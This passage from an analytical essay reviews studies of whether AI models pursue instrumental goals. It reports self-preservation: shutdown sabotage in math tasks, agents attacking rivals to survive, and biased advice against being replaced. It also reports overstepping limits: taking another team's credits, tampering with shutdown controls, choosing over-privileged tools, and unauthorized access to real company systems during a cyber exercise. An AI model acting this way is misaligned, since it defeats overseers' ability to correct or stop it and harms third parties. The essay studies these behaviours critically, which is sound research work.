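Scoring actions avoids some of these difficulties. The research group Palisade had models solve a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment to find out why. A model that allowed the shutdown could not submit its answers, so the user had in effect given it conflicting instructions.

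Each condition had 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
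| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions. The last condition is the most useful for the question of imputation because it kept the original instructions and changed only the timing. Staying on had value only while answers were outstanding, as Menger would have said of a tool whose product nobody needs any more. The experiment gives no sign that these models had a drive to survive that continued after the task was done.

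The evidence has limits. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind found that its own wording worked better than Palisade's, so small changes in phrasing matter a great deal. In 89 percent of the noncompliant runs with the advance instruction, Gemini's output also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

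A reader of the post and a member of the team disagreed about what the result means for instrumental convergence. The reader argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its math is already reasoning as the thesis describes. On this view, clear instructions outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means. The team member distinguished this *narrow* convergence from a *general* kind, in which training leaves a model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. Narrow convergence and instruction following would be enough to explain the results, which neither support nor rule out the general kind. The reader replied that no general tendency is needed, since a capable model can work out in each task that staying on would help.

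Every run had the same task, so the experiment can't settle the dispute. To show convergence, researchers would have to vary the goal while keeping the opportunity to avoid shutdown the same.

### Survival when no task requires it

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents with no assigned task on a grid where every move used energy and an agent died when it ran out. The prompts described the rules and possible actions without setting survival as a goal. In one test, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, and both Gemini models did so in half. Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy.

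A model that values survival even without a task might have learned to value a means as an end, but role-play could explain the same behavior. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. The reported percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so even these large differences would be based on only a few runs.

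In another test, the agents were told to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only in a third of trials when it crossed deadly poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. However, even the models that always walked into the poison got only about half as far as they did on the safe route. If the poison killed them before they reached the treasure, even an agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had no reason to enter it.

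*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tests whether a model's advice changes with its role. The model sees test scores for a system in use and for a candidate replacement that scores up to 5 percentage points higher, then recommends whether to switch. It responds to each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends against switching as the system in use but recommends switching as the candidate.

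The rate was above 40 percent for 13 of 23 models, and ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. Models cited switching costs when placed in the old system's position but dismissed them when placed in the candidate's. Reversals were most common when the candidate was less than 2 points better. When asked a neutral version of the question, models usually gave the same verdict as in the candidate's position, although they also tended to keep the old system when the gap was small.

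If a model valued survival only as a means to its goals, it should object much less to being replaced by a successor that shares them. Describing the successor to Qwen3-30B as a fine-tuned version of the old model lowered the rate from 76.6 to 67.9 percent. In the variant that reasons before answering, the rate fell from 33.2 to 16.7 percent. The remainder might reflect a preference for survival that persists when it no longer serves the model's goals. It might equally reflect role-playing, since the prompt casts the model as one of two rivals, and a debater assigned a side would argue the same way. A low rate can also mislead. When Migliarini and colleagues used real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker models, so it may have been deferring to any challenger instead of weighing the evidence.

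### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), the best-controlled study so far, tested ten models on seven office-style tasks on a simulated computer, without threats or invented characters. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The official remedy is to reduce usage and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. In another, the model must finish an analysis before its machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, but the model can find it in the files. A program checks the state of the machine afterward, so no judge has to interpret the model's words.

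Each task has eight versions that differ in one respect at a time. The ten models ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
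| Vague policy | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut give the clearest evidence that the models' use of a means depends on whether it serves their ends. The versions differ only in whether the shortcut helps, and its use fell from 17 runs to one when it no longer did. Making the shortcut useless is similar to removing the chests from the maze, but unlike the maze agent with its keys, these models almost always left the shortcut alone.

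Blocking the official route had the largest effect, while telling the model that success was critical had none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar pattern in chess, where agents tampered with the board more often when told they could not win by normal play. In both settings, the behavior depended on whether honest means could still achieve the goal.

Ambiguity explains some of the shortcuts, since a vague policy produced ten more than a clear one, but it can't explain them all. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits. Role-play is a less likely explanation here than in the survival simulation. Only 11 of the 1,680 records contained clear remarks about being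 in a test, though a model may suspect a test without saying so.

Results varied more across models than across conditions. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In the budget task, when the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits it was short from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

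GLM-5.1 broke a rule but took only what the task required. This differs from hoarding keys and falls far short of the unlimited pursuit of power that, according to Thorstad, the argument for catastrophe requires. However, the benchmark was not designed to detect hoarding, because its short tasks leave a model little time to use a surplus.

The results give mixed support to the claim that different goals yield the same means. Several of the seven tasks could lead a model to seize resources or resist shutdown, and models sometimes did both. But three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so a shortcut's convenience may have mattered more than its general usefulness. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

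*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines behavior closer to the hoarding of keys. Its agents can finish a task with any of several tools, some of which carry more access rights than the task needs. Many mainstream models chose tools with more access than they needed, or switched to them after a temporary failure. Extra training that took access rights into account reduced this considerably.

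An agent that takes access it does not need could have come to value access for its own sake. It could also have learned that powerful tools fail less often, in which case choosing one is a sensible precaution for the task, but the agent ignores the risk to everyone else. The study does not establish the mechanism. Researchers could test the second explanation by making both tools equally reliable, letting the agent learn this from experience, and seeing whether it still chose the one with more access.

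### Reckless pursuit outside a simulation

All of these experiments took place in simulations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal anything. It did find two problems. The models recklessly kept trying to complete the exercise even when this could cause harm, and they tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money to pay for something its plan required, and when that failed, it switched to a free alternative. The model sought a resource, as Bostrom's list would predict, but it sought the money for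 a particular step, not to save for later.

The incidents are therefore further evidence that a model's choice of means depends on its ends, but they also show why this is not enough for safety. The people who set the exercise wanted to measure the models' abilities without harming anyone, and the exercise was only a means to that end. Claude Mythos 5 pursued the exercise without the limits that this larger purpose implied, like a chef who breaks the eggs in a rush to fetch the cocoa.

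The model's own recent activity also seems to have made it more likely to continue. In reruns from points near its harmful actions, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. This resembles a habit because the behavior continued despite an instruction the model would otherwise have followed, although it arose within a single run and not through training.

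In a simulation of the case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in real ones.
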